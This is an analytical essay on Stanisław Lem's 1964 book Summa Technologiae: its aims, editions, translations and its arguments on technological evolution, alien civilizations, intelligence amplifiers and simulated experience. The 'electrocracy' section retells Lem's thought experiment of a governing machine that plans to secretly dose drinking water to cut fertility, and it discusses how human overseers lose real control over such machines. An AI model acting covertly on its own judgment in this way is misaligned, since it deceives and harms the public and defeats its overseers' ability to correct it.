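# Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae (1964): its aims, argument, editions and later verdicts

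## What is Summa Technologiae, and what did Lem set out to do?

*Summa Technologiae* is a book-length essay by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) about what technology could become over centuries and longer. Lem published it in Kraków in 1964, three years after his best-known novel, *Solaris*. In eight chapters and a short conclusion, he asks whether anyone can sensibly write about the future, compares the history of machines with that of living species, and considers how common civilizations are in the universe. He then discusses thinking machines, artificial experience, the automatic growth of knowledge and the redesign of the human body. The first complete English translation, by the media theorist Joanna Zylinska, appeared in 2013.

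### A novelist who had read Wiener

Lem came to the subject from medicine. According to Bednarek-Michalska's *Bibliografia polska Stanisława Lema*, he started medical school in his native Lwów (now Lviv, Ukraine) in 1940, worked as a mechanic's helper and welder during the German occupation, returned to medicine in 1944 and completed the course in Kraków in 1948. From 1947 to 1950 he was a junior assistant in a seminar on the study of science under Mieczysław Choynowski, who was writing to research institutions across Canada and the United States asking for books. When the books came, Lem could not read them. Majewski's *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018) quotes an interview in which Lem remembered learning English from Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, slowly and with a dictionary in his hand, like Champollion at the hieroglyphs.

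Wiener, an American mathematician, had founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took the name from the Greek word for a helmsman. The field grew out of wartime work on machines for calculating trajectories quickly, and out of meetings at Harvard where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and doctors exchanged ideas. They noticed that the same equations described certain processes in calculating machines and in human nerves. The most important of these was feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and corrects the next one. A thermostat works this way, and so does a hand reaching for a glass. When the corrections keep overshooting, the system swings back and forth, and Majewski gives the movement disorders of Parkinson's disease as an example.

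Feedback lets a system keep itself in balance while its surroundings change, an ability called homeostasis. Body temperature is the textbook example. In 1948 the British psychiatrist William Ross Ashby built a machine, the Homeostat, that imitated this ability, and Majewski counts it as the first practical success of cybernetics. Cybernetics attracted Lem because it had a single vocabulary for organisms, machines and perhaps whole societies. He had already tried it out in *Dialogues* (1957), which he said came from his captivation with the field. The timing also helped. Leś (2015) notes in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* that cybernetics was just then moving from disgrace to a key place in Soviet science.

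Lem had much less access to what Western writers were saying about the future. He lacked the new Western literature of forecasting, and he had no post at a research institution. He later wrote, as Leś reports, that he was not a professional specialist in any of the disciplines the book touches. The science-fiction author Marek Oramus told Culture.pl that Lem wrote the *Summa* with practically no contact with Western materials, and thinks this was a blessing because Lem had to come up with everything himself. Oramus overstates this a little. In the first two chapters, at least as they now stand, Lem discusses the English physicist Patrick Blackett, the Austrian physicist Hans Thirring, the French writer on cybernetics Pierre de Latil and the British novelist Olaf Stapledon. In the preface to the first edition, he also credited a Soviet book, the astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky's *Universe,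 Life, Intelligence* (1962), with a crucial part in shaping his own.

### The title

The title plays on the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century work on Christian doctrine. A *summa* is a compendium of a whole field. In the introduction to her translation, Zylinska calls Lem's title a pastiche and describes the book as a secular edifice of knowledge meant to rival Aquinas's. Lem's official website, Lem.pl, uses nearly the same phrase.

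The Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski goes further. According to Majewski, Jarzębski reads the title as a sign that Reason has replaced God as the principle that orders the world. This Reason is a power independent of biology that evolves in its own directions. The idea is easier to spot in Polish, where Lem's word is *rozum*. Zylinska translates it as "intelligence" because that is the usual word in astrophysics and artificial intelligence research, so English readers see "reason" less often than Jarzębski did.

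Majewski does not accept the parallel with Aquinas. God is the one absolute principle in Aquinas's work, and every question in it depends on him. Reason matters a great deal to Lem, but he avoided treating anything as an absolute. The two books also have almost nothing in common as writing. Aquinas wrote a rigorous treatise, while Lem wrote an informal essay several hundred pages long, with few references and a loose line of argument. Majewski concludes that Lem picked the title for its sound and ambition.

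This seems right about Jarzębski's reading but is a weaker objection to Zylinska's, because a writer can try to rival a book's scope without copying its method or first principle. In a 1964 review of the *Summa*, the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski had already joked that a true theological counterpart would need hypotheses about adding a fourth member to the Trinity. Leś is harsher and sees Lem's easy borrowing from Aquinas as a symptom of a general carelessness about the past.

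### Aim and method in "Dilemmas"

Lem opens chapter 1, "Dilemmas", by apologizing for taking up the problems of our great-great-grandsons when we can hardly cope with our own. He admits that this looks ridiculous, but says that writing about tomorrow is the only thing he knows how to do. In *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae*, the literary scholar Hayles reports that Lem also hoped his book would establish his credibility.

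Lem says his subject is whatever in our civilization "can be guessed and deduced from the premises known to us today", however unlikely it is to come about. He puts technologies at the foundation, defining them as means of reaching goals that a society sets collectively, within the limits of its knowledge and social aptitude. He adds that technologies also bring about goals "that no one has identified at the outset", so a civilization consists of both intended and unintended results. Lem says he would not need to examine how particular technologies work if people could act as God does in Genesis, calling for light and getting only light.

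But Lem thinks people hardly ever know for sure what they are doing. Alchemists looking for the philosopher's stone invented porcelain. None of the discoverers of atomic energy aimed to destroy life on Earth, though by 1964 that had become possible. Lem thinks conscious purpose plays a larger part in technology as knowledge grows, so accidents like the porcelain become rarer. But he warns that the remaining surprises can be almost apocalyptic.

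Lem explains the origin of technology through homeostasis, the effort of all living things to master their environment, or at least not to give in to it. Evolution has supplied them with skeletons that resist gravity, fins and wings, jaws and shells, and eventually a regulated body temperature that makes an animal less dependent on the weather. Technologies continue the same work by artificial means, and Lem describes them as man's organs. Unlike most animals, which adjust to their surroundings, humans change theirs to suit themselves. They have not got very far with this, and Lem remarks that man is as helpless against an earthquake or a falling meteorite as he was in the last ice age.

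He then takes the idea to its extreme and imagines people who can regulate the Sun. Anyone able to switch stars on and off could also wipe out inhabited planets, and Lem does not trust promises of good behaviour or what he calls "so-called humanism" to prevent this. He argues instead that the "only way to deal with technology is with another technology."

He barely defends this. His nearest thing to an argument is in the next paragraph, where he observes that customs and norms are also homeostatic systems and need stable conditions in which to form. When children's lives no longer repeat those of their parents, the old have little to teach the young. On this account, morality loses its influence just as technology speeds up, which leaves only technology to keep technology in check. But Lem's own caveat applies to the cure as well. In his example, atomic energy could free humanity from its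 limited oil and coal, but it produces radioactive waste that nobody knows what to do with. He writes that every remedy has drawbacks, and that their extent usually comes as a surprise. In a discussion of the book that Majewski quotes, Lem said that he was describing the actual state of affairs and had not written out of enthusiasm.

The same chapter contains a long attack on forecasting. Rapid change makes people want forecasts, but it also makes the forecasts go wrong sooner. In the late nineteenth century, the American novelist Edward Bellamy described the year 2000 but deliberately left out all inventions unknown to his contemporaries. The experts of Lem's own day did no better. In a 1948 book, Blackett tried to foresee nuclear weapons up to 1960 and assumed that they would stay in the kiloton range because no target would be worth a bigger bomb, although Thirring had already described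 the theory of the hydrogen bomb in print in 1946. Others overestimated progress. Around 1955 people expected industrial power from nuclear fusion in the near future, but by the time Lem was writing, the estimates had slipped to the 1990s or later. In Lem's view, the unknown consequences of a technology are a much harder problem for forecasters than its date of arrival.

Lem lists the reasons predictions fail with a novelist's irritation, as if they were flaws in a plot. New technologies can appear fully formed, like Athena from the head of Zeus, and surprise even the specialists, as cybernetics did. No self-respecting author, in his view, would use such a device. People also extend whatever is new in a straight line. Nineteenth-century illustrators drew a future full of balloons, and Lem's contemporaries filled outer space with "ships" that had helmsmen and watch officers.

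Lem also discusses people's wish for an ending. If someone had told a thinker of the 1930s that by 1960 two hostile halves of the world would each have weapons able to annihilate the other, Lem says, the thinker would have predicted either total destruction or total disarmament. Instead, more than fifteen years passed with neither. Lem compares the world to a sick man who expects either to recover soon or to die quickly, and never considers that he may go on moaning into old age.

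Lem offers a better model, an episode from Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, a novel that covers some two billion years. Martians invade Earth as clouds of viruses, and humans fight them for centuries without realizing that the clouds are intelligent. Neither side wins. The viruses change so deeply that they enter the human genotype, and a new kind of human results. Lem likes the structure of this episode, however probable it is, because the conflict ends in an outcome that neither side could have named at the start.

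Lem jokes that he has been clipping the branch he is sitting on, but he continues anyway. He explained how he could do so most clearly much later, in a note on Lem.pl, where he says that he wrote about what could happen, not what would. He compares the *Summa* to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak. The comparison fits the wording of chapter 1 well enough, but it is also convenient, because possibilities that never come true do not count as errors. Majewski still classes the book as futurology, though of an untypical kind, and says that Lem announces in many places that he intends to predict. Both views are probably fair, since Lem maps possibilities but plainly expects some of them to come true, and he was pleased to take credit when they did.

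Discussing *Summa Technologiae* with philosophers in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne*, Lem said that the book circled around a slogan, the call to "catch up to and even overtake Nature". He admitted that the slogan had amusing associations, presumably with the Soviet campaigns to catch up with and overtake the capitalist West. The idea is that living organisms already solve problems that human engineers cannot, so engineers should study how life does it in order to surpass its results, not merely copy them. The *Konstruktor*, or Designer in Zylinska's translation, is the imagined engineer who is to do this, and he stands for humanity's technical powers. Lem later described him on Lem.pl as a perfectly rational being. Majewski finds Lem's goal paradoxical, because Western thought has usually supposed that people rise above nature through culture, while Lem wants them to go beyond nature by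 nature's own means.

### Editions and translations

Lem kept altering the book. Zylinska quotes the biophysicist Peter Butko, who calls it a work in progress that Lem corrected partly on the advice of scientists who had read it. He got plenty of early feedback in 1965, when, according to Bednarek-Michalska, five scholars discussed the book over two issues of *Studia Filozoficzne*. A Polish academic library in Zamość catalogues the second edition, from 1967, as enlarged, at 579 pages, against the 470 that Majewski gives for the first. Since Lem had taken out a whole chapter, he must have added a good deal elsewhere, unless the printer used a smaller page. Further editions came out in Kraków in 1974 and in Lublin in 1984, the latter with a new afterword, "Twenty Years Later", in which Lem reflects on futurology.

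Sources disagree about which edition is the fourth. Zylinska counts a reissue in 1964, so she calls the 1974 edition, from which she translated, the fourth. In Polish usage, the fourth is the edition published in Lublin in 1984. Majewski, Leś and Okołowski (2003), in *Stanisław Lem*, all cite it that way, and the bibliographic entry for Lem's *Summa technologiae* (1984) describes it as the fourth, extended edition, based on the 1974 text. The Zamość catalogue lists the 1967 edition as the second, which fits this count. Zylinska also says that Lem wrote the afterword, "Twenty Years Later", in 1982 and appended it to the fourth edition, which therefore cannot date from 1974. The fourth edition is the one from 1984. The English translation lacks the afterword because it is based on the third.

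Lem removed the chapter "Art and Technology" (*Sztuka i technologia*) after the first edition, when Kołakowski had criticized it severely. In 1988 he remarked that its subject had since become topical. Sources disagree about where the chapter stood. Majewski calls it "the original first chapter", while other descriptions of the 1964 edition list it as the ninth and last. No catalogue entry with a table of contents for the first edition is at hand to settle this, but the last place looks much more likely, because "Dilemmas" opens with "We are going to speak of the future" and then introduces the book's subject and method, which would be odd in a second chapter. Majewski may simply have meant a chapter of the first edition.

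Polish publishers have kept the book in print since then. Open Library's *Summa Technologiae* (1964) lists a 1996 reprint by Interart. Wydawnictwo Literackie, the original publisher, published Lem's *Summa technologiae* (2000) as a volume of his collected works, with an afterword by Jarzębski. The newspaper publisher Agora included the book in another collected edition around 2010, and Lem Wiki's *Summa Technologiae* records a Polish edition from 2020.

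*Summa Technologiae* was translated in Eastern Europe and Germany long before it appeared in English. The Russian translation came out in 1968 and the Hungarian in 1972. Majewski dates the German translation to 1974, while Lem Wiki, which names the publisher as Insel, gives 1976. Serbo-Croatian followed in 1977, Latvian in 1987, Bulgarian in 1988 and Czech in 1995. Leś notes that some Western critics who did not know Polish read the *Summa* in Hungarian. Since the English version, translations have also appeared in Spanish (2017), Chinese (2022) and Ukrainian, as *Сума технології* (2023).

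The English translation took forty-nine years to appear, partly because of Lem himself. Leś cites Hayles's view that Lem responded with bluster to a proposal to translate the book, doubting that American translators were capable of it, and that he seemed to have in mind the sort of money Hollywood pays for a bestseller. Lem complained that nobody in the West outside Germany had dared to try, though he also used to tell of a young woman who set out to translate the *Summa* and had to give up. Zylinska, whom the University of Minnesota Press approached in 2009, says the story made her more determined.

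## How does Lem get from biological evolution to thinking machines?

Lem makes one argument across chapters 2 to 4 of the *Summa*, with many digressions. Evolution has built extremely complex regulators, including the human brain, without any understanding. Human science is now growing faster than human brains can follow. People will therefore need new regulators of their own, and they may have to build them much as evolution did, with no theory of how they work.

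### Species and machines

Lem opens "Two Evolutions" by asking, "Does technology cause us, or do we cause it?" Farming had no single inventor and developed so gradually that each generation found the existing methods natural. Lem thinks major technologies still emerge this way, because their consequences outlast anyone who could have intended them. This idea underlies technoevolution, the development of technology seen as a process comparable to biological evolution.

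To classify this process, Lem borrows a ranking from Pierre de Latil's *Thinking by Machine* (1956). De Latil sorts "effectors" (any systems that can act) by their degrees of freedom. Hammers, adding machines and fire detectors are at the bottom because they have no feedback. Above them, a steam engine's regulator corrects itself towards a built-in goal, a computer takes its goal from a programmer, and animals and people program themselves. A species has more freedom than any of its members because it can change its own bodily organization. The highest rank is a system that also chooses the material it builds itself from. De Latil's example is the spontaneous creation of matter in the astronomer Fred Hoyle's theory of the cosmos.

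Lem thinks technology is a better and more easily checked example, because it can transform itself completely and use anything the universe contains. He then adds a further degree of freedom, the ability to make "off-catalog" materials that do not exist in the universe at all. A theosophist might call a system that could do this God, but Lem considers it possible. He argues that stars do not produce typewriters, yet typewriters are possible, so the universe leaves some possible structures unrealized, perhaps including some subatomic particles. The typewriter is weak evidence for new particles, because it is only a new arrangement of ordinary atoms.

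Lem begins his comparison with species by describing the birth, triumph and decline of a species in terms vague enough to fit machines, then admits that he has been describing both. New forms start out small and clumsy, and they resemble what came before. The first birds were feathered lizards that fluttered more than they flew. The first aeroplane, copied from the kite, could barely leave the ground, and the first car looked like a coach with its shaft cut off. When a new design succeeds, it branches out, as the car did into buses, fire engines and tanks. A threatened line may grow enormous, and Lem compares the last zeppelins of the 1930s with the giant dinosaurs. Other lines survive in a niche, and he imagines the motor lawnmower as the last descendant of the car. He extends the comparison to fashion, since chrome plating attracts buyers much as a peacock's plumage attracts a mate.

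Some of Lem's parallels between biological and technological evolution are stronger than others. He puts the brontosaurus in the Cretaceous, but it lived in the Jurassic, some eighty million years before the dinosaurs died out, so its size can hardly have been a symptom of their decline. He also concedes that fountain pens streamlined like aircraft gain nothing comparable to what a harmless insect gains by looking dangerous.

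Lem's parallel between biological and technological evolution is mostly descriptive. He says the two look alike because both are material processes with similar freedom and "similar dynamic laws", going on inside self-organizing systems, but this mostly restates the resemblance. Darwin's theory explains species through inheritance, variation and selection. Lem describes plenty of variation and competition among machines, but he never says what corresponds to inheritance. Engineers can also take a jet engine from one design and put it into an unrelated one, whereas mammals cannot take gills from fish. Konior, in *Existential Technologies*, an essay on the *Summa*, observes that we still arguably lack an *Origin of Species* for technology, a theory of why some things get made and others do not.

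Lem comes closer to a causal account when he asks why industrial technology took off in the West. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had compared it to a run of sixes at dice, in which enough discoveries happened to follow one another to start a chain reaction. Lem replies that inventive individuals must also appear in a society whose customs leave some room for invention. If the two never coincide, a civilization may stay in the Neolithic for good. This hypothesis is sensible but owes very little to biology.

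Lem's argument depends more on the differences between biological and technological evolution than on the similarities. Nature has no designer, so he has to ask how life began without one. He says that if the first cell came from a lucky draw in a cosmic lottery, any attempt to engineer very complex systems is futile. He rejects the lottery because there are more possible enzymes than stars, and chance alone could take forever to find the right ones. He prefers to think that matter organizes itself quite routinely under the right conditions. His inference about engineering is doubtful, since engineers who know what they want don't have to rely on luck, but it shows why the origin of life matters so much in a book about machines.

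Evolution and human technology also use different methods. Evolution cannot stop a faulty organism to redesign it, because every change has to be useful at once. Yet it works with a very versatile part, the cell, which has the same basic structure in chamomile and crocodiles. People can abandon one technology for another and use any material they like, but the devices they make are specialized. Pliers, drills and hammers each copy a single movement of the hand. People also have theories, though often only after the invention. The steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and German engineers found the shape of the V2 rocket by testing models in a wind tunnel. Lem thinks such trial and error can produce a dynamo but not an atomic reactor.

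Lastly, Lem states the common view that bioevolution is amoral, while people can be held responsible for what they do with their tools. He then partly retracts it, because technology also changes what people consider wrong. He suggests that if we could resurrect the dead, killing would be no more a crime than a slap in anger.

Lem concludes the chapter by arguing that nature is too complex for unaided human beings, so they must place a series of intermediaries between themselves and nature, each a stronger amplifier of the intellect than the last. He expects these to be in some sense cleverer than their makers, but adds that "'cleverer' does not yet mean 'rebellious.'"

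### The silent universe

Lem introduces "Civilizations in the Universe" by comparing humanity to a castaway, who can try to guess his future from his own past but would learn much more from the smoke of distant ships. Older civilizations, if we could observe them, would show us where technology leads. Lem owes much of the material to Shklovsky's *Universe, Life, Intelligence*, which collected the astronomers' calculations and supplied the chapter's central term, "miracles". Shklovsky used it for things in the sky that have no natural astronomical explanation, just as a motorway has no geological one.

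Astronomers expected miracles because they assumed that a civilization would keep using more energy and eventually do engineering on the scale of stars. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that it might dismantle its large planets and build a shell around its sun to catch all the light. Lem reports that if energy production on Earth grew by a third of one per cent a year, it would increase ten billion times in 2,500 years. The figure printed in the English translation is wrong, since that rate gives a factor of about 4,000. A factor of ten billion needs about 0.9 per cent a year, but that is also modest, so the argument still holds.

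The astronomers Ronald Bracewell and Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that about a billion stars in our galaxy have planets. If each system produced a civilization that lasted as long as its sun, neighbours would be less than ten light-years apart. But when Frank Drake's group at Green Bank in the United States listened to two nearby stars in 1960, they heard only noise. Nor had anyone seen anything in space that only a civilization could explain. The astronomers concluded that civilizations must be short-lived. If they last less than 20,000 years on average, the nearest one should be about a thousand light-years away, which would explain the silence. Von Hoerner estimated an average lifespan of 6,500 years and a 65 per cent chance that self-destruction was the reason.

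Lem calls this naive. He argues that an average has exceptions. Even if only a thousand civilizations out of a billion survived for hundreds of millions of years, they would spread among the stars and we should see their works. He suspects von Hoerner of presenting the anxieties of modern man as a law of the cosmos.

In the section "Hypotheses", Lem sets out three explanations for the silence of other civilizations. They may be rare but long-lived. They may be common but short-lived, the possibility Shklovsky discusses most. Or they may be common and long-lived, but grow explosively for less than 20,000 years and then develop in some other way. Lem favours this last explanation, and takes the silence as evidence that the rapid technological growth of the past few centuries is a passing phase and that whatever follows it cannot be seen from outside. We expect the future to hold enormous power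 stations, much as a caveman would have expected large, well-made flints, but an advanced civilization may need the best regulation more than the most energy.

Lem's objection to von Hoerner also applies to his own argument. If most civilizations stop expanding, a few should still carry on, and those few should be visible. Lem says in "Future Prospects" that a very small fraction may keep up the early pace. His possible answer is that their engineering might look natural to us. Astronomers must try every natural explanation before they invoke intelligence, so they may have been looking at alien works for years. But in that case the sky may not be silent, and we cannot learn much about technology from its apparent silence.

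Lem's case against the view that civilizations are rare is also inconclusive. A Russian scientist whom he calls Baumsztejn argued that intelligent life might arise on only a few planets, perhaps just one, because human evolution depended on so many accidents. Lem fairly replies that this shows only that *humans* must be rare, since rodents might have produced intelligence if primates had not. But it does not follow that intelligence is common. Lem assumes that Earth is typical, and he grants that the rarity hypothesis "does not have to be wrong". In a personal aside, "Votum Separatum", he guesses that other intelligences exist but behave in ways we would not recognize as intelligent. Some might redesign themselves to suit their planet instead of changing the planet.

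### The megabyte bomb

Lem begins "Intelectronics" by admitting that his cosmic hypotheses rested on further hypotheses. He then looks for a reason on Earth why explosive growth should end, and finds it in the statistics of science. He says that the number of scientific journals has doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century, and that at this pace the current 100,000 or so will become a million by 2000. He miscalculates again here, because the 36 years from 1964 to 2000 allow only 2.4 doublings, which gives about 530,000 journals. Reaching a million would take until about 2014.

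Two other figures matter more. The number of scientists doubles every ten years, but the number of discoveries doubles only every thirty. Taking the starting values as 1, this gives:

| Years from the start | Scientists | Discoveries | Discoveries per scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 60 | 64 | 4 | 1/16 |

Science therefore needs ever more people for each discovery, and the supply of people is finite. Lem claims that in about fifty years every inhabitant of the Earth would have to be a scientist, but this contradicts his own figures. At a doubling every ten years, the number of scientists grows by a factor of 32 in fifty years, so about 100 million of the world's 3.3 billion people would already have had to be scientists in 1964. Starting from a more plausible three million, and ignoring population growth, the limit is about a century away. The mistake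 barely affects his argument, because even a thirtyfold error in the starting number moves the date by only fifty years. Lem himself expects the curve to start bending in thirty to seventy years.

In "A Megabyte Bomb" he restates the problem in cybernetic terms. Science is a channel that carries information from the world to civilization, and any channel has a limited capacity. Recruiting scientists is like laying more cables side by side. The new scientists produce more information, which calls for still more scientists, until there is nobody left to recruit. Lem calls this point the information barrier. Science continues beyond it, but scientists can no longer investigate everything and have to choose what to study.

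Choosing which research to pursue is dangerous because nobody knows in advance what will prove useful. Lem compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, and warns that someone who buys only half the tickets may win nothing. This is practically impossible if the tickets are bought at random, since the buyer should expect about five hundred prizes. The worry makes more sense if a civilization depends on a few particular discoveries, as in his example of energy. A civilization must learn to use its next source of energy before it exhausts the present one. Lem says that if coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, people would probably have lacked the power they needed to develop atomic technology.

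He describes what may follow as a game against nature with three outcomes. If civilization loses, it gives up one field of research after another and becomes narrowly specialized. It might survive disturbances in its star but not an epidemic, and it might have to restrict births or the choice of profession. If it draws, it seals itself inside an artificial world that supplies a different kind of information, and outside observers can no longer see it. This "encystment" is his most concrete suggestion for how a flourishing civilization might fall silent.

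To win, people would need channels of unlimited capacity. Lem says artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number is also limited. The remaining options are machines that think far better than people, or information farming, in which knowledge grows automatically without any brain. He leaves information farming to a later chapter.

### A machine that nobody understands

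Lem wants to build an intelligence amplifier, not an artificial person. He expects that people will one day be able to copy a living brain electronically, but says nobody will bother, just as physicists who can turn mercury into gold have better things to do. He credits the idea of the amplifier to Ashby, the builder of the Homeostat. The amplifier would multiply thought as a crane multiplies its operator's strength. Very few people score above 180 or 190 on intelligence tests, whereas a machine that multiplied the average a hundredfold would have an IQ of 10,000. IQ ranks people against one another and does not measure quantities of thought, so this figure is only rhetorical.

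The difficulty is that the designer must make something cleverer than himself. Lem argues that if he writes its program, the program limits its intelligence, and he is trying to lift himself by his own hair. Engineers can instead do without a program and treat the amplifier as a "black box", a device whose inputs and outputs they know but whose inner workings they do not.

Lem's example is an aquarium of ciliates, single-celled animals that have swallowed powdered iron with their food. Changing a magnetic field changes how the animals move, so the field serves as the input and their behaviour as the output. Experimenters have thus made a working system from parts they hardly understand. Lem admits that the system does nothing useful, and many cyberneticists preferred electronics, but he thinks the principle is sound. Similarly, a man who jumps over a ditch cannot write down the mathematics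 of the jump, although his brain must in some sense carry it out.

The parallel with biology supports Lem's argument here, because evolution has already produced black boxes that regulate themselves superbly, including people. This proves that such devices are possible and that nobody needs to understand them first. It does not show how to make one in a reasonable time. Evolution took billions of years, and Lem admits that he does not know where to begin. He concludes that "we're halfway there", more or less, because we know that the task has a solution, but this is an optimistic estimate.

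### The dangers of electrocracy

Lem is much less cheerful about letting such a machine govern. He starts with the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's proposal for a steel mill with a "brain" that would keep it in balance like a living organism. Since an organism will destroy others to survive, Lem asks whether the mill may ruin its competitors. Beer left such questions to a board of owners. Lem objects that the brain would still make moral decisions whenever it cut wages or dismissed workers, and that if it had to ask the board about everything, it would no longer regulate itself. The board also couldn't get a list from it of the harm it was about to do, because a black box doesn't contain that information.

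One remedy is to put a bigger black box in charge of the others. In "The Dangers of Electrocracy" Lem imagines one that must maintain a nation's standard of living and finds the population is growing too fast. It learns of a harmless chemical that reduces fertility and decides to add it secretly to the drinking water. This would be cryptocracy, or secret rule, so the designers require the machine to announce its plans. They also give a human advisory board the power to veto those plans, and the board rejects the chemical.

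The machine then finds that births fall where people use a certain medicine against tooth decay, and it recommends the medicine. The board's scientists test it on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the mutation it causes lowers fertility only in combination with a second mutation, which comes from a baldness remedy that animals do not use. The machine has found only a correlation and has no information about genes, so it has not concealed the cause. Lem adds that a century later people may discover that prosperity has brought a short tail on every sixth child, or a general decline in intelligence, since clever people are harder to regulate.

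The story is far-fetched, but its logic is good. It requires only a machine that pursues its goal by means that neither it nor its supervisors understand, without malice or rebellion. Lem concludes in "Cybernetics and Sociology" that people should use machines to model society and solve particular economic or administrative problems, but should not let them rule. A society's goals change, and a regulator may go on serving the old ones. Society, he writes, "cannot give up the burden of having to decide about its own fate".

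This is hard to reconcile with the best-known English summary of the argument, Lee Billings' *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014). Billings, a science writer, finds a paradox in the *Summa*, which is that to keep control of our fate, we must yield our agency to far more powerful minds that we cannot fully understand. He presents superhuman intelligence and information farms as the only way to keep progressing.

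Billings is right that Lem believes unaided brains will fail and that civilizations do what they have to do more than what they want. But Lem also allows for a draw, denies that he is predicting the fall of civilization, and considers the most complete victory to be one that uses no minds, human or electronic. Most importantly, he distinguishes between getting knowledge from a machine and giving it power, and he rejects the bargain that Billings describes.

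Lem may not be able to keep the two apart. The advisory board in his story had full authority and used it conscientiously, and it still approved the medicine. People using an amplifier with an IQ of 10,000 would be in the same position every day, because they could refuse its advice but could seldom tell when they should. Lem never explains how people who depend on such advice would keep more than a formal right to decide. He does not endorse Billings's paradox, but his best example makes its conclusion hard for him to avoid.

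## How far did Lem think technology could go?

In chapters 5 to 8 of the *Summa*, Lem sets very few limits on what technology could achieve, though he gives no dates. He thinks people could one day build anything that the laws of nature permit, including better human beings. Where those laws forbid something, people could build a separate world with different laws.

### Copying nature and going beyond it

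Lem calls this power pantocreatics, "an ability to achieve all possible goals", including goals that nature does not realize. It involves gathering information, which he expects to become automatic, and using it. He divides this use into two overlapping fields. Imitology reproduces natural processes and creates things that nature allows but has never made. Phantomology builds less and less likely things, up to processes that natural laws rule out.

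Lem counts making a car as imitation. A herd of elephants and giraffes could trample clay into the mould of a car, and a volcano could fill it with molten ore. This will never happen, but no law of nature prevents it, so a car factory only raises the probability of something already possible. By this definition nearly all engineering is imitation, so readers can learn little about an invention's originality from the label.

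Lem distinguished between plagiarizing nature and creating something new, and once considered "plagiarisms and creations" as a subtitle for the book. A plagiarist repeats nature's steps, but an engineer can also reach the same result by another route, as chemists do when they synthesize penicillin instead of growing mould. In Lem's boldest example, scientists could write down the information in a human egg's chromosomes as chemical formulas, build new chromosomes from the formulas and start an embryo, without repeating any of human evolution. The result would still be a copy of a human being, but anyone who can read the code that well can also change it, and would then be creating rather than copying.

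To copy nature, people need models, and Lem thinks models are useful because they leave things out. A painter cannot explain how his brain produces a picture. His twin brother would be a nearly perfect model of him but could not explain it either, so we would learn more from a machine that paints badly. Making a model more lifelike in one way can make it less lifelike in another. To make an electronic brain as unpredictable as a real one, engineers add a generator of random signals, which no real brain contains.

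Mathematical theories leave out even more. Lem compares the mathematician to a mad tailor who knows nothing about bodies and cares only that each garment is consistent, however many sleeves it has. Some of the clothes would fit an octopus, but most fit nothing. Physicists search the tailor's warehouse for something that fits the world, and Werner Heisenberg found in it the matrix algebra he needed for quantum mechanics. In Lem's view, a theory can work without nature itself being mathematical, just as a ladder can get people up a mountain although no rung corresponds to any part of the mountain. The Designer, his imagined engineer, therefore asks whether a theory is useful, not why the world exists.

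Comparing a theory to a ladder works poorly when the theory correctly predicts things its inventors had never heard of. Lem raises this problem himself and asks where the extra information comes from. He answers that phenomena are connected, so a correct guess about one leads to others. He admits, though, that the information theory of his day could not settle the question. If he is right, the connections inside a good theory must match some of the connections in the world, so a theory resembles its subject more than a ladder resembles a mountain.

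### Inside the phantomatic machine

Lem uses the word phantomatics for the production of artificial experience that a person cannot tell from reality. He introduces it with a thought experiment that falls short of this. Technicians record all the signals in a man's sensory nerves while he sits on a veranda overlooking a garden and smells a rose. Later they put him in a tepid bath in a dark room and play the signals back. He sees the garden again, but if he tries to get up and reach for a railing, he grasps air, because the recording cannot change in response to his actions.

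A phantomatic machine responds to its user by reading the signals the brain sends to the muscles and instantly adjusting the signals it sends back. When a visitor to a simulated ancient Egypt turns his head, he sees the other end of the pharaoh's throne room. The program can only be general, since nobody can foresee everything the visitor will do. The other characters need some independence, and a convincing Einstein would require a machine as intelligent as Einstein.

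Suppose a customer orders a simulated trip to the Rockies. Afterwards an attendant removes the electrodes and shows him out, but he walks into an earthquake and a Martian invasion, because his awakening was part of the program. Then he finds himself back in the chair, where a polite technician explains the trick and sends him home. When he goes to work the next day, he finds that an old wartime shell has destroyed his office, and he can't tell whether he is still in the machine.

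He can test whether he is still inside the machine by doing a hundred squats. A simple machine controls only nerve signals and cannot put lactic acid into his muscles, so if he does not get tired, he is still inside. A better machine defeats this test by letting him really exercise, or by adding carbon dioxide to the air he breathes. He can also visit a philosopher he knows and start a conversation. This might work, because intelligent conversation is much harder to fake than Martians, but it depends on how good the machine is.

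Lem thinks trivial secrets are the easiest way to expose the illusion. Suppose the customer knows that a certain drawer in his desk sticks. The machine cannot read this from his memory, because Lem supposes that every brain stores memories in its own code. If the drawer sticks, the customer is very probably at home. If it slides open, he seems to have exposed the illusion, until his wife tells him that the carpenter repaired the drawer that morning. He cannot safely ask a friend for help, because the friend may be part of the program, and the machine could then use whatever the customer tells him.

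The customer can therefore find it "highly probable, but never absolutely certain" that he is in the real world. In the drawer test, a stuck drawer is strong evidence that he is, because the machine would have to reproduce an obscure detail by luck. A smooth drawer is weaker evidence that he is not, because carpenters do repair drawers. If engineers ever learned to read individual memories, even a stuck drawer would prove nothing.

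*The Metaphysics of Stanisław Lem's Phantomatic Worlds* approaches such cases through the philosopher David Chalmers, who rejects the sceptical view of virtual worlds and argues that a table in a simulation is a real table made of data. This doesn't help Lem's customer much, because he has a wooden desk at home and may be wrong about whether he is touching it. Chalmers's argument is better suited to people who have never lived outside a simulation.

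All this is peripheral phantomatics, which works through the sensory nerves and controls the facts that reach the brain but not what the person makes of them. A customer who wants to be Napoleon will see Napoleon's face in the mirror, but he will not speak French unless he has learned it. Central phantomatics stimulates the brain's pleasure centres directly. Lem cites an experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in which rats with an electrode in the brain pressed a pedal up to eight thousand times an hour to stimulate themselves. He compares central phantomatics to drug-taking and says it could never be an art. Phantomatics covers many separate claims, and Livingston argues in *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back* that they do not form a single testable thesis.

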